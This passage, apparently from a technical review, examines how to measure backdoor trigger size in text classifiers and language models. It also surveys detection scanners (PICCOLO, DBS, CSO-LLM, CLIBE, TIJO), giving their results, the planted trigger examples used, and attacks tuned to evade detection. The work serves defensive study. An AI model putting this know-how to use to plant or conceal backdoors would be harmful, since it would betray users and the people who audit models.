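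Finally, $E$ averages the smallest number of insertions each text needs, much as a margin is found separately for each image, so it differs from minimal trigger size even when everyone agrees on the unit. If nine reviews need one insertion and a tenth needs eleven, the average is 2.0, but a single insertion already reaches a 90% success rate. $E$ also covers only one known trigger, and a different word might need fewer insertions. On Amazon reviews, two-letter triggers in the same model ranged from 1.07 insertions for "uw" to 3.17 for "ks".

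*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (2023), a security review, lists the minimum number of triggers as one way to judge stealth. Its benchmark instead uses changes in fluency, grammar errors and sentence similarity.

### Distance, fluency and meaning

Language models represent each token by an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Distances between embeddings are meaningful, unlike distances between identity numbers, but they reflect how words are used. "Good" and "bad" appear in similar sentences and can have similar embeddings, so swapping them may count as a small change even though it reverses the meaning of a review. Each model also learns its own embeddings, so a given distance may be large in one model and small in another. Embedding distance can't measure the size of an inserted word, because there is no original word to compare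 it with.

Comparing embeddings of whole sentences solves the last problem but can still rate a conspicuous trigger as a small change. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) compared ten attacks on film reviews using automatic scores and seven human judges. One attack inserts "I watch this 3D movie" at a random place, often in the middle of a phrase. It scored highest for similarity to the original text on both sentence embeddings (0.818) and ParaScore (0.939), which rates paraphrases. Yet judges asked to pick out suspicious texts missed it only 22.1% of the time, the lowest rate of all ten. They missed a rewrite in casual language 64.3% of the time, although its embedding score was only 0.639.

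The similarity scores are high because most of the original words remain. The judges' exact percentages are uncertain because each attack had only 20 poisoned texts, but the gap is large.

Fluency is usually measured by perplexity, which shows how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the $m$ words of a text the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_m$, the perplexity is

$$(p_1p_2\cdots p_m)^{-1/m}.$$

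*Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) uses perplexity as a measure of stealth. A four-word text in which every word has a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. Inserting the trigger "cf", with a probability of 1/10,000, raises the perplexity to about 40 if the other probabilities stay the same. In a 100-word text, the same insertion raises it to 10.7. The change in perplexity therefore depends on the length of the text, as does the trigger's share of the text.

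The change in perplexity can also be negative, which makes little sense for a size. In You and Lowd's tests, inserting the film sentence lowered perplexity by an average of 123.2, so the altered reviews were more natural than the originals by this measure. This is probably because the originals are short fragments, which are hard to predict. Rewriting reviews in biblical English lowered perplexity by 270.7, but the judges missed only 36.4% of these texts.

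Other studies found similar conflicts. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) reports that texts rewritten by a language model usually had lower perplexity and fewer grammar errors than the originals, but their similarity scores fell. In *Punctuation Matters! Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Language Models* (2023), inserting rare words scored best on automatic measures of fluency, grammar and similarity, probably because it left most of the sentence unchanged.

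### Triggers made of grammar or style

A trigger that is a sentence structure or a writing style has no fixed word to count. Edit distance can still be calculated, but it mostly measures how much the rewriting changed the text. One example from You and Lowd turns "routine, harmless diversion and little else" into "It's just a chill, low-key distraction and that's about it", which changes almost every word but keeps the meaning close.

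Tao and colleagues suggest measuring such triggers by perplexity or the number of grammar errors, but perplexity has the problems just described, and a well-written paraphrase may contain no errors.

A style can still be made smaller in a loose sense. In attacks that imitate a whole style, You and Lowd replaced the style with one of its features. Using only the old-fashioned vocabulary of biblical English hardly changed the attack success rate (99.7%, against 99.6% for the full style), but the share of texts that the judges missed rose from 36.4% to 45.0%. For the style of tweets, using only informal language and slang raised the success rate from 95.9% to 97.3%. The number of features would be a poor measure of size, though, because there is no standard list of features and some are much more conspicuous than others.

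Rewriting can also change a text's meaning. When You and Lowd tested an attack based on sentence structure, the judges agreed with the sentiment label for only 17.7% of the samples. If a rewritten review has become positive, a model that classifies it as positive is correct. Any measurement of these triggers therefore has to start with a check that the rewritten text kept its meaning.

### Small triggers in clean text models

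Tao and colleagues use word counts to compare natural triggers with planted ones. Their natural trigger "tomatoes" is one word long and flips 90% of test reviews on a clean model. The two planted triggers they show, from poisoned sentiment models, are six and eight words long. This doesn't show that the clean model is easier to attack, because a search might find shorter triggers in the poisoned models too.

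Small natural triggers are common. All 14 of Tao and colleagues' normally trained text models had triggers of at most ten words with success rates above 80%. In one model for IMDB reviews, a single word had a success rate of 84.78%. In models that sort news articles into four topics, triggers of two to six words worked more than 90% of the time.

Wallace and colleagues had already found that a one-word trigger could be enough to make a text classifier fail. They tested models on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. One trigger cut accuracy on the "implies" pairs from 89.94% to 0.55%. The drop in accuracy includes every wrong answer, so it isn't an attack success rate for one target class.

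Some of these triggers carry meaning. *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024) puts "nobody" in front of a sentence about a woman buying something from a vendor. The result is ungrammatical, but a person might reasonably read it as a denial. Tao and colleagues' natural trigger for turning negative reviews positive is "compelling refreshing refreshing", which is praise. "Tomatoes" is a clearer example of model failure, because the word has no bearing on whether a film is good.

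### Ties between models

Text trigger sizes are small whole numbers, so many models have the same one. Three of the film-review models that Tao and colleagues searched each needed a four-word trigger, with success rates above 94%. Image trigger sizes can be fractional, and their differences are often large enough to rank models.

The effect is worst at one or two words. Suppose a tester knows the highest success rate that any trigger of one, two or three words can reach in three models:

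| Model | One word | Two words | Three words | Minimal size at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91% | 97% | 99% | 1 |
| B | 89% | 96% | 99% | 2 |
| C | 35% | 91% | 98% | 2 |

Models A and B are almost equally easy to attack, but B's minimal trigger size is twice A's. B and C have the same minimal trigger size, although a one-word trigger works on 89% of texts in B and only 35% in C. The average percentage improvement used to rank image defences would be +100% if hardening turned A into B, and zero if it turned B into C.

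Averaging over many class pairs can produce finer differences, but a sentiment model has only two pairs, one in each direction.

### Success at a fixed budget

An alternative is to fix the trigger's length in tokens or words and report the success rate. In the example, one-word triggers succeed 91%, 89% and 35% of the time, which describes the three models much better than their minimal trigger sizes of 1, 2 and 2.

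Both scores come from the same curve. Let $a(k)$ be the highest success rate that any trigger of at most $k$ words can reach. The fixed-budget score is $a(k)$ for a chosen $k$, and minimal trigger size is

$$d_\tau=\min\{k : a(k)\ge\tau\}.$$

A budget that is too large hides the differences again. At three words, models A, B and C are within one percentage point of each other. Tao and colleagues also used a search with a fixed budget of ten words, which succeeded more than 80% of the time on film reviews and more than 92% on news articles. These success rates show that the models are vulnerable, but not whether fewer words would have been enough.

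Shen and colleagues' objection about text length also applies. A model tested on short comments may look weaker than one tested on long reviews only because one word has more influence in a short text. Testing both models on texts of similar length would fix this.

For text, success rates for triggers of one, two, three and perhaps five words are therefore more useful than minimal trigger size alone. They make small improvements visible, and a reader can still work out the minimal size for any threshold. The budget has to specify the unit, the position and whether the attacker may replace words or only insert them. A fixed budget doesn't help with style triggers, because they have no length.

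### Why the anomaly index fails with two classes

The anomaly index can never flag a class in a two-class model, such as a sentiment classifier. Suppose the two trigger sizes are $s_1<s_2$. The median is halfway between them, so both lie at the same distance from it:

$$M=\frac{s_1+s_2}{2},\qquad |s_1-M|=|s_2-M|=\frac{s_2-s_1}{2}.$$

The median of these two equal distances is the same number, so the MAD is also $(s_2-s_1)/2$. It cancels out, and both classes have the index

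$$\frac{1}{1.4826}\approx 0.67,$$

far below the threshold of 2. Sizes of 1 and 1,000 words give the same result as sizes of 4 and 5. If the two sizes are equal, the formula divides zero by zero.

More classes don't always help, because trigger sizes in text often tie. If a four-class news model has trigger sizes of 3, 4, 4 and 4 words, the median is 4 and the MAD is zero. The index for the first class is then infinite, although its trigger is only one word shorter than the others.

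Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, name sentiment classification as a case where such tests don't apply. Their alternative examines each class separately. For each input, it finds the smallest change that flips the model's answer, then checks how often the same change works on other inputs of that class. The average is the expected transferability, or ET. For two random inputs, let $P_{\text{both}}$ be the probability that each one's change works on the other, and $P_{\text{neither}}$ the probability that neither does. In the remaining cases only one change works, which counts as half, so

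$$\text{ET}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,(P_{\text{both}}-P_{\text{neither}}).$$

In a clean model, changes made for one input usually fail on another, which keeps ET at or below 1/2. A planted trigger works on nearly every input, which pushes ET above 1/2. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of classes or the unit of trigger size.

Xiang and colleagues tested the method on six image datasets. It may work less well on text, because part of their argument for clean models assumes that inputs vary continuously, as pixel values nearly do. Words are discrete, and many reviews could share the same smallest change. If the search returned "tomatoes" for most reviews in the clean sentiment model, ET would be close to 0.9, and the test would falsely detect a backdoor.

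## Searching for the smallest trigger in text

BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, which gives 30,000 possible one-token triggers, 900 million two-token triggers and 27 trillion three-token triggers. A program that tested 1,000 triggers a second would need 30 seconds to test all the one-token triggers, ten days for the two-token triggers and more than 850 years for the three-token triggers. Newer models have larger vocabularies. Qwen3, a family of open language models, has over 150,000 tokens, and *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of three-token candidates at more than 3 quadrillion.

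Image searches use gradient descent to avoid testing every possible trigger, but a word can't change gradually as a pixel can. The model looks up each token's embedding in a table, and the table has no entry halfway between "cf" and "bb". Gradients show how a small change to an embedding would affect the model's answer, but the changed embedding usually doesn't match any token.

### Mixing words and rounding

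The usual way out is relaxation, which means solving an easier problem that allows more answers. At each position in the trigger, the search inserts a weighted mixture of all the token embeddings instead of a single token:

$$\sum_j \alpha_j\,e(c_j),\qquad \alpha_j\ge 0,\qquad \sum_j \alpha_j=1.$$

Here $e(c_j)$ is the embedding of token $c_j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its weight. The weights can change gradually, so gradient descent works again. At the end, the search replaces each mixture with the token that has the largest weight.

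Rounding can destroy the trigger. Suppose a vocabulary has three words, each with a two-number embedding, and the model adds up the embeddings of the inserted words to get totals $u$ and $v$. The model classifies a negative review as positive if $6uv-1 > 0$.

| Inserted text | $(u, v)$ | $6uv-1$ |
|---|---|---|
| "apple" | (1, 0) | −1 |
| "river" | (0, 1) | −1 |
| "stone" | (0, 0) | −1 |
| half "apple", half "river" | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
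| "apple river" | (1, 1) | 5 |

The best one-position mixture, half "apple" and half "river", flips the review's predicted label. Rounding the mixture gives either "apple" or "river", and neither word flips the label. Using the mixture therefore gives a minimal trigger size of one word, when the true size is two.

This couldn't happen if the score were a linear function of the embedding, because a mixture's score would be the weighted average of its words' scores, and so never higher than the highest of them. Transformers, the type of network behind BERT and most current language models, are far from linear. They are also trained only on real tokens, so their response to a mixture is largely arbitrary, as Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*.

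In principle, relaxation could also provide a lower bound on trigger size. Every real trigger is a mixture in which one token at each position has all the weight, so if no mixture over three positions works, no three-token trigger does either. Gradient descent can't show that no mixture works, because it may have missed one that does.

*PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues) describes a case of failed rounding in a sentiment model from TrojAI's sixth round. The planted trigger was the word "immensity". A search that allowed any embedding found one that flipped all 20 sample sentences, but the nearest real word, "lankan", flipped only 25%.

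### Keeping the pieces of a word together

One model's planted trigger was the word "immensity", which BERT-style models split into "im", "men" and "sity". A token search called GBDA, run with three positions, gave high weights to "im", "van" and "duty" in every position. No combination of the search's top ten candidates succeeded more than 70% of the time, while the planted trigger always worked.

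Liu and colleagues' scanner, PICCOLO, mixes whole words from a list of about 7,000 common ones. A fixed table converts each word into up to seven tokens, padded with blanks, so raising the weight of "immensity" raises "im", "men" and "sity" together, in the right order. This word-level search recovered the planted word. On the sixth-round test models, switching back to tokens lowered PICCOLO's accuracy from 90.7% to 81.9%.

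A search over the shorter list may well miss a model's smallest trigger, because the list leaves out rare strings such as "mb", which Li and colleagues used as a trigger.

Long triggers are even harder. One sixth-round model had the seven-word trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". No single word or pair of words from it worked well, but "discern belief commentator" did, so the minimal trigger size is at most three words. PICCOLO's search ranked "commentator" only 330th among the likely words. Finding the three-word version by trial and error could require testing all ordered triples of the top 330 words, about 36 million.

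PICCOLO therefore doesn't try to recover the complete trigger. It first tests whether the likely words flip the sample sentences. If they don't, it checks whether the model depends unusually heavily on any of them:

1. Take a set of ordinary sentences and insert the word into half of them.
2. Train a simple linear classifier to detect the word from the model's internal summary of each sentence. The classifier's weights, $\theta$, show which numbers in the summary record the word's presence.
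3. Vary each number in the summary across its normal range and record how much the model's preference for the target class changes. These changes form a second list, $I$.
4. Multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. If the total is above a threshold, flag the model.

For example, if $\theta$ is (2, 0.1) and $I$ is (5, 0.2), the total is 10.02, because the number that records the word also strongly influences the answer. If $\theta$ is (0.1, 2) instead, the total is only 0.9. The threshold is roughly the largest total for any word in a clean model. This check can expose a backdoor from part of its trigger, but it doesn't measure the trigger's size, since a word can strongly influence the model without changing the classification of any text by itself.

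Liu and colleagues tested PICCOLO on 3,839 models, 1,932 of them poisoned. Most came from TrojAI's fifth to seventh rounds, and the rest had backdoors triggered by sentence structure or by substituted synonyms. The fifth and sixth rounds used sentiment classifiers, and the seventh used models that label names as people, places and so on. The triggers in these rounds were characters, words or phrases, and some worked only in one half of the text.

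PICCOLO's AUC was around 0.9, compared with 0.70 for GBDA and 0.53 for T-Miner, which trains a second network to insert triggers. AUC is the chance that a scanner rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. PICCOLO came first in the sixth and seventh rounds. The fifth round is weaker evidence about scanners in general, because many triggers appeared in both that round's training and test models, and a scanner could do well by memorising them.

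### Lowering and raising the temperature

Shen and colleagues' method, usually called DBS, deals with rounding during the search. It gives every token a number $w_j$ and calculates the weights as

$$\alpha_j=\frac{\exp(w_j/\lambda)}{\sum_k\exp(w_k/\lambda)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the temperature. A high temperature spreads the weight over many tokens, and a low one concentrates it on a single token. With three tokens and $w = (2, 1, 0)$:

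| Temperature | Weights |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.993, 0.007, 0.000 |

At any temperature, the result lies in the convex hull of the token embeddings, the set of all their possible mixtures, whose corners are the real tokens. Starting at a low temperature would keep the search near the corners, but the loss there rises and falls so sharply that gradient descent soon gets stuck on a word that doesn't work as a trigger.

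DBS starts at a high temperature and checks the loss at regular intervals. If the loss is low enough, it halves the temperature. Otherwise, it multiplies the temperature by five, up to a limit of 2, and adds random noise to every $w_j$ to move the search elsewhere. This works because a planted trigger should have a very low loss at any temperature, so a high loss suggests that the search is stuck. DBS saves a trigger only when every position has settled on one real token and the loss is still low.

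Shen and colleagues tested this procedure with each part removed in turn, on 20 clean and 20 poisoned models per task. Without the lower temperatures, the search flagged 13 to 15 of the 20 clean models, while the full method flagged at most one. Mixtures that fool a model are evidently common even in clean models. When the temperature could fall but not rise again, the search missed four to six of the 20 poisoned models, while the full method missed one to three.

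The main test covered three TrojAI rounds, including the eighth, in which models answer questions about a passage. The paper's introduction gives the total as 1,584 models, but the groups it lists add up to 1,548. About half were poisoned. These are the accuracies on the test sets:

| Round and task | DBS | Word swapping | ASCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6: sentiment | 95.4% | 85.4% | 76.6% |
| 7: names | 91.6% | 89.7% | 68.6% |
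| 8: questions | 90.5% | 78.3% | 69.5% |

Word swapping, which Wallace and colleagues used to find triggers such as "zoning tapping fiennes", always works with real words and uses the gradient to estimate which replacement would help most. ASCC uses mixtures of tokens, with a penalty that pushes each mixture towards a single token. DBS beat both, although its lead over word swapping in the seventh round was under two points. DBS took about 200 seconds per sentiment model.

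### A fixed length and a low loss

DBS always searches for a trigger of ten tokens. It flags a model if the best trigger's loss is below a threshold, which Shen and colleagues set using models they already knew to be clean or poisoned. Finding a ten-token trigger shows only that the minimal size is ten or less, which is also true of many clean models.

A search for an image trigger can start with a large patch and gradually shrink it. Liu and colleagues give three reasons why this doesn't work for text. There is no easy way to change a text trigger's length smoothly. Transformers represent long, meaningful triggers such as sentences in a complicated way, so a search for individual tokens is unlikely to find them. And a search that starts with many words will find some that also change a clean model's predictions. To avoid these false alarms, DBS checks its candidate triggers for sentiment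 models against a second, clean model, so that words of plain praise or criticism don't count.

A trigger can also have a high success rate without a low loss. If a trigger makes a two-class model give the target class a probability of 60% on every review, its success rate is 100%, but its loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. In one set of tests, Shen and colleagues used a loss threshold of 0.3, so a model with this trigger would have passed as clean.

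DBS was also tested against attackers who keep the loss from falling too far. With moderate settings, the planted triggers worked 79% to 85% of the time, and DBS classified 80% to 85% of models correctly. With the strongest setting, DBS's accuracy dropped to between 55% and 65%, but the triggers worked only about half the time.

A tester could still measure trigger size with DBS by running it with one token, then two, then three, and stopping at the first trigger that reaches the required success rate on new texts. At 200 seconds a run, trying every length up to ten tokens would take about half an hour per sentiment model. As with image searches, the result would be an upper bound on the minimum trigger size.

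A tester can try every one-token trigger on a text classifier. If none reaches the required success rate, the minimal trigger size is at least two tokens. Testers cannot rule out a patch size for images this way.

### Growing a trigger one token at a time

Li and colleagues' method, CSO-LLM, comes closer to measuring size because it doesn't fix the length in advance. It tests language models that act as classifiers by answering with a single word, such as "positive". A candidate trigger $z$ goes at the end of the prompt, and its score for target class $t$ is

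$$M_t(z)=\text{average of }\big(p(\text{true class})-p(t)\big)$$

over sample texts from the other classes. The score is near 1 if the model stays confidently correct and near −1 if the trigger makes it confidently wrong.

On its own, this score favours words that naturally belong to the target class. Li and colleagues show this with a sentiment model, Flan-T5-small, in which they planted the trigger "Tell me seriously". The best single token for turning negative reviews positive was "Effective", while "seriously" ranked 830th out of about 30,000. The full planted trigger ranked 1,892nd among the three-token candidates.

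These scores are enough to work out the minimal trigger size almost exactly. Let $f$ be the share of negative reviews that a trigger turns positive. Each of those reviews adds a value between −1 and 0 to the average, and each of the others adds a value between 0 and 1, so

$$-f\;\le\;M_t(z)\;\le\;1-f.$$

"Effective" scored 0.241, the lowest of any single token, so no single token could flip more than 75.9% of the reviews. The three-token trigger "rolls deeply eficient" (spelled that way in the model's vocabulary) scored −0.9990, so it flipped at least 99.9%. At a 90% threshold, the minimal trigger size on these reviews is therefore two or three tokens.

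For a clean version of the same model, the best scores were 0.306 for one token and −0.9967 for three, so its minimal size is also two or three tokens. A test based on trigger size might not distinguish the two models. Many of the best triggers for the clean model are words of praise in several languages, and some readers might agree that adding enough praise makes a review positive.

To separate planted triggers from words like these, CSO-LLM adapts the class subspace orthogonalization penalty described earlier for images. It compares the direction in which the trigger moves a text in the model's internal features with the direction from that text to real examples of the target class. The more closely the two directions agree, the larger the penalty $C_t(z)$. The search minimises $M_t(z)+\lambda C_t(z)$. With $\lambda$ at 50, "seriously" rose from 830th place to second, while "Effective"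 fell from first to 2,354th.

The discrete version of the search uses real tokens. It scores every token on its own and keeps the best 20, then tries inserting every token at every position in each of these, and again keeps the best 20. It stops when another token improves the score by less than 5%. The embedding version also adds one position at a time, but uses gradient descent to choose the embedding, which doesn't have to match any real token.

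Li and colleagues compared both versions with earlier scanners, using "Tell me seriously" and "mb" as triggers. They ran the scanners on ten clean models for each task and ten poisoned models for each kind of attack. A detection counted only if the scanner also identified the right target class. The times are for a smaller Qwen3 model.

| Scanner | Qwen3-4B, seven topics: detected | Clean flagged | Flan-T5-small, sentiment: detected | Clean flagged | Minutes per model |
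|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, discrete | 38 of 40 | 1 of 10 | 77 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 1,400 |
| CSO-LLM, embedding | 35 of 40 | 2 of 10 | 71 of 80 | 1 of 10 | 20 |
| PICCOLO | 1 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 54 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 60 |
| DBS | 15 of 40 | 9 of 10 | 21 of 80 | 7 of 10 | 8 |

The discrete version also recovered 55 of the 60 planted tokens in the Qwen3-4B models with the "Tell me seriously" trigger. PICCOLO recovered three and DBS one.

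The gap may partly reflect how well the older scanners adapt to new models. Li and colleagues had to modify both, and DBS normally sets its detection threshold using examples of clean and poisoned models of the same kind. But a buyer with an unfamiliar model would face the same difficulty.

CSO-LLM missed every model with the trigger "fabulous magnificent", because the penalty discourages such words. The attack also made other, unplanted words of praise flip a median of 42% of reviews in those models, compared with 13% in models with the "Tell me seriously" trigger.

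The length at which the search stops is still not the minimal trigger size. The score ranges from −1 to 1, so with $\lambda$ at 30, the value used in the main tests, a difference of 0.07 in the penalty outweighs any difference in the score. The search therefore selects an inconspicuous trigger of three tokens over an obvious one of two. To measure size, a tester would have to drop or at least weaken the penalty and stop at the first length that reaches the required success rate.

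Growing a trigger token by token can also miss words that work only in combination. This kind of search could find "Tell me seriously" because "seriously" has some effect by itself. The SOS attack trains the model to respond only when every trigger word is present, so a partial trigger has little effect to guide the search. SOS was also the hardest of three advanced attacks for DBS, which judged 87.5% of the SOS models correctly, compared with 95% and 100% for the others.

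Checking every ordered pair of tokens would remove this risk for two-token triggers, but it would be slow. By Li and colleagues' running-time formula, one pass through their 58,000 English tokens takes roughly four to seven minutes for one target class, if the search stops at three or four tokens. At that rate, checking every pair would take five to nine months on the same graphics processor.

For language models that write free text, Reese and colleagues conclude that the number of possible inputs makes traditional detection infeasible. BAIT, the scanner that won both TrojAI rounds for these models, searches for the attacker's planted response instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word of the response, then checks whether the model assigns unusually high probabilities to the tokens that follow. This can reveal a backdoor, but it doesn't measure how small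 a trigger would activate it.

### Changing the model instead of the text

Searching for trigger words is even less useful when the trigger is a style or a sentence structure. In *CLIBE*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead look for a small change to the model's weights. They reason that such a backdoor depends on a group of internal units that stay inactive on ordinary text, and that slightly changing the weights can activate them without any trigger.

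CLIBE takes a few texts from one class and adjusts the weights in one layer until the model assigns them to another class. It multiplies every weight by $1+\delta$ and limits the size of $\delta$ for each column of the weight matrix. Without a limit, the search could make any model assign every text to the same class.

CLIBE then runs the altered model on other texts from the original class and records how far the target class's score is above or below that of the highest-scoring other class. In a poisoned model, the change should affect nearly all of these texts in much the same way, whereas in a clean model it should work on the few texts used to find it but have mixed effects on others. CLIBE therefore flags the model if the spread of the results is too small. It uses the spread rather than the average because an attacker could train the backdoor to be less confident.

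In tests with three kinds of changing trigger, CLIBE's average AUC was above 0.95. Zeng and colleagues also scanned 49 popular models on Hugging Face and found one that probably had a backdoor.

The evidence is mixed on whether word searches can detect backdoors triggered by sentence structure. Shen and colleagues report 95% accuracy against one such attack, but they tested only 40 models and seem to have chosen the threshold after seeing the results. Zeng and colleagues found that success against this attack depended heavily on which clean texts the search used. They calculate that a search using randomly chosen texts would find a word trigger with an 80% success rate less than 5% of the time. The searches may sometimes succeed because the attack's rewritten sentences often begin with phrases such as "when you" or "if it", which a word search can find.

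CLIBE did badly in Li and colleagues' comparison. It flagged all ten clean models in both tasks in the table and detected only 9 of the 120 poisoned ones. The triggers were fixed words, which CLIBE was not mainly designed to find, but that doesn't explain the false alarms.

A tester could reverse CLIBE and look for the smallest weight change that sends nearly all texts to the target class. This would give style triggers a size, which word counts can't do. But the size would describe a change to the model, which an attacker who can only send it text can't make.

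### Triggers that need both an image and a word

Some models take an image and a question about it and choose an answer from a fixed list. An attacker can plant a backdoor that works only when the image contains a certain patch and the question contains a certain word. In *TIJO* (2023), Sur, Sikka and colleagues search for the patch and the word together.

They couldn't search for the patch in pixels. The models use a separate object detector, which picks out 36 regions of the image and passes on a list of features for each. If the detector ignores a random starting patch, the gradient says nothing about how to improve it. TIJO therefore looks for a single change to the features and adds it to all 36 regions. It also puts one token at the start of the question, which it chooses by word swapping. After each step, the replacement token $c$ is the one that minimises

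$$\big(e(c)-e(c_{\text{now}})\big)\cdot\nabla L,$$

where $c_{\text{now}}$ is the current token and $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its embedding. This estimates how much the swap would change the loss.

On models whose backdoor needs both an image trigger and a text trigger, TIJO had an AUC of 0.92. Its AUC was 0.67 when it searched only image features and 0.46 when it searched only words. Neural Cleanse and DBS, which each search one kind of input, scored 0.50 and 0.48.

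TIJO does not trade off the size of the image part of a trigger against the size of the text part. The text part is always one token long, and the penalty on the size of the feature change is set to zero, so the search does not favor a small trigger in either part. Sur and colleagues dropped the penalty because it tended to make detection worse. The effect was slight for models whose backdoor needs both parts, with an AUC of 0.92 under no penalty or a weak one and 0.91 under one a hundred times stronger.

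Success rates are a poor measure of a model's robustness if trigger size is unlimited. When Sur and colleagues tried to detect these backdoors from the recovered triggers' success rate instead of their loss, the AUC fell to 0.53, close to chance, because large enough feature changes could also flip clean models' predictions.

A size in features would be hard to convert into a patch size anyway. *TIJO* attempts to turn the feature changes back into image patches, but the patches almost never worked, even for models in which the feature changes succeeded nearly every time. The word search was more accurate, recovering the planted word in about 76% of the models that needed both parts. Some of the misses were close, such as "ladders" for "ladder".

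Even a perfect search would need an exchange rate between pixels and words. Suppose the smallest working triggers for two models are:

| Model | With one word | With two words |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100-pixel patch | 60-pixel patch |
| B | 80-pixel patch | 70-pixel patch |

If a word counts as 5 pixels, A's smallest trigger has a total size of 70 and B's has 80, so B is more robust. If a word counts as 50 pixels, the totals are 150 for A and 130 for B, so A is more robust. The right number of pixels per word depends on how easily an attacker could add a word or a sticker without anyone noticing, not on anything in either model, so a tester would do better to publish the whole table than a single combined size.
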